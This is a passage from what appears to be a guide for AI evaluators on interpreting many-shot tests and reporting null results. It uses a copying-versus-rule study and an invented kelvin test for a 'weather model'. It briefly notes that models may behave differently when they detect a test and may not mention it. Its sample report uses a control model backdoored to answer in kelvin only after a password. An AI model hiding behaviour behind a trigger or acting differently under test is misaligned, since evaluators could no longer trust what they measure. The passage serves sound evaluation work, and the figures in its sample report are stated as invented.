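A model can give the right kind of answer by copying a nearby demonstration. Yang and colleagues built a task in which copying and following the rule lead to different answers. Each prompt assigns endings to made-up words, such as "-or" for big, "-il" for small, "-um" for one and "-nak" for many. It then shows three of the four combinations of size and number and asks for the missing one. For "big many wug", the rule gives "wug-or-nak". The closest demonstration turns "big one zud" into "zud-or-um", so copying its endings gives "wug-or-um".

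They measured the preference as

P(copy) = p_copy / (p_copy + p_rule)

where the two terms on the right are the probabilities of the copied answer and the rule-based one. Of 17 models, six had a P(copy) of at least 0.70, eight had one of at most 0.30, and three fell in between. Size did not explain the difference. Pythia-12B copied, while the much smaller Qwen3-1.7B followed the rule.

Two further checks support this reading. Removing the closest demonstration made the copied answer less likely, while removing unrelated lines had little effect. The models were also asked for the answer without being given candidates, and those that preferred the rule-based answer were generally the ones that could write it.

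The researchers used training to stop ten copying heads in a small model from attending to the misleading ending, but the model still never wrote the correct form, so preventing copying did not create the missing ability. A test that has a model choose between two given answers can therefore make it look closer to success than it is.

The evaluator of the weather model can build the same conflict into the kelvin test. One demonstration gives the temperature of a warm bath as 311 K, and the final question asks about an ice bath. A model that has learned to use kelvin should answer about 273 K, while one that copies the demonstration would answer 311 K. A classifier that checks only for the letter K would count both as successes. Yang and colleagues used one artificial task, in three versions, so their method is more useful to an evaluator than their exact percentages.

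### Current guidance for evaluators

Official guidance covers much of this procedure, but not how to interpret a null result. The most recent is the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science's *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), written for outside evaluators by a group of ten members that includes the UK, the US and the European Union. It recommends dividing test items into three separate groups:

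- two to five items for exploring the model's behaviour by hand
- 70–80% of the items for adjusting prompts and settings
- 20–30% for the final test, which the evaluator doesn't look at until the adjustments are finished

In a many-shot test, the evaluator should also draw new sets of demonstrations for the final stage. Otherwise the reported result could depend on sets the evaluator chose because they had done well.

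The network also recommends repeating each item, reading the transcripts of failed runs, and recording every setting tried, including discarded ones. Some of its warnings point to other causes of false null results. A provider may run a model in a degraded form, so evaluators should first check that its scores roughly match published ones. Models may also behave differently when the input suggests a test, as a prompt with hundreds of odd demonstrations easily could, and they may notice the test without mentioning it.

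However, the document excludes the interpretation of results. It also excludes propensity evaluations, which measure how likely a model is to behave in a certain way, and tests that try to get around a model's safeguards. Many of the tests that use many-shot prompts fall into these two groups.

The UK AI Security Institute asks its researchers to set a baseline, choose a specific type of analysis and run a pilot study. They report negative results as well as positive ones, partly so that colleagues don't repeat the work. These reports help readers interpret a null result, because one failed prompt means little unless they know how many others the team tried.

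METR, which tests AI models for dangerous abilities, recommends in its *autonomy evals guide* that evaluators correct failures that are easy to fix. It warns that this method may still underestimate a model if a fixable limitation never shows up as a specific failure, or if the evaluator mistakes one for a real limit. Treating a real limit as fixable would overestimate the model. The guide is an early draft, and measurement has not become easier since. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly…* (2026), Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues at METR report that the abilities models need for AI research are also becoming more difficult to measure.

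### Reporting a null result

A useful null report states which prompts the evaluator tried, how often the behaviour would have to appear to count, and what the controls showed. For the weather model, with invented results, it could read as follows:

> We gave the model 64 sets of demonstrations in which an assistant answers in kelvin, with four sets for each of 16 combinations of source, topic match, diversity, format and framing, in random order. We tested each set with 4, 16, 64 and 256 demonstrations and collected 20 answers at each length. None of the 5,120 answers used kelvin. We count a set as working if it brings out kelvin in at least 10% of answers at any of these lengths. With 95% confidence, at most 5.2% of sets drawn in the same way would work, averaged over the 16 combinations. For any single combination the limit is 60%, because we tried only four sets of each. If 1% of answers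 were enough for a set to count, the overall limit would be 25%. We ran the same test on a copy of the model trained to use kelvin only after a password. Without the password, 57 of the 64 sets brought out kelvin. When a demonstration gave a warm bath as 311 K, this copy usually gave the correct temperature for an ice bath instead of repeating 311 K. The original model answered ordinary questions equally well after kelvin and Celsius demonstrations of the same length. Its mean negative log-likelihood (NLL) for correct kelvin answers fell from 14.2 without demonstrations to 9.8 with 256. The NLL of wrong kelvin answers fell by almost as much, so the model may have learned only the format. Both were still falling at the longest length. These results make it unlikely that demonstrations of this kind commonly bring out kelvin in this model at the lengths we tested. They do not rule out an unusually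 effective set, a combination that works only some of the time, a longer prompt or recovery through fine-tuning, and they do not show that the model is unable to convert temperatures to kelvin.
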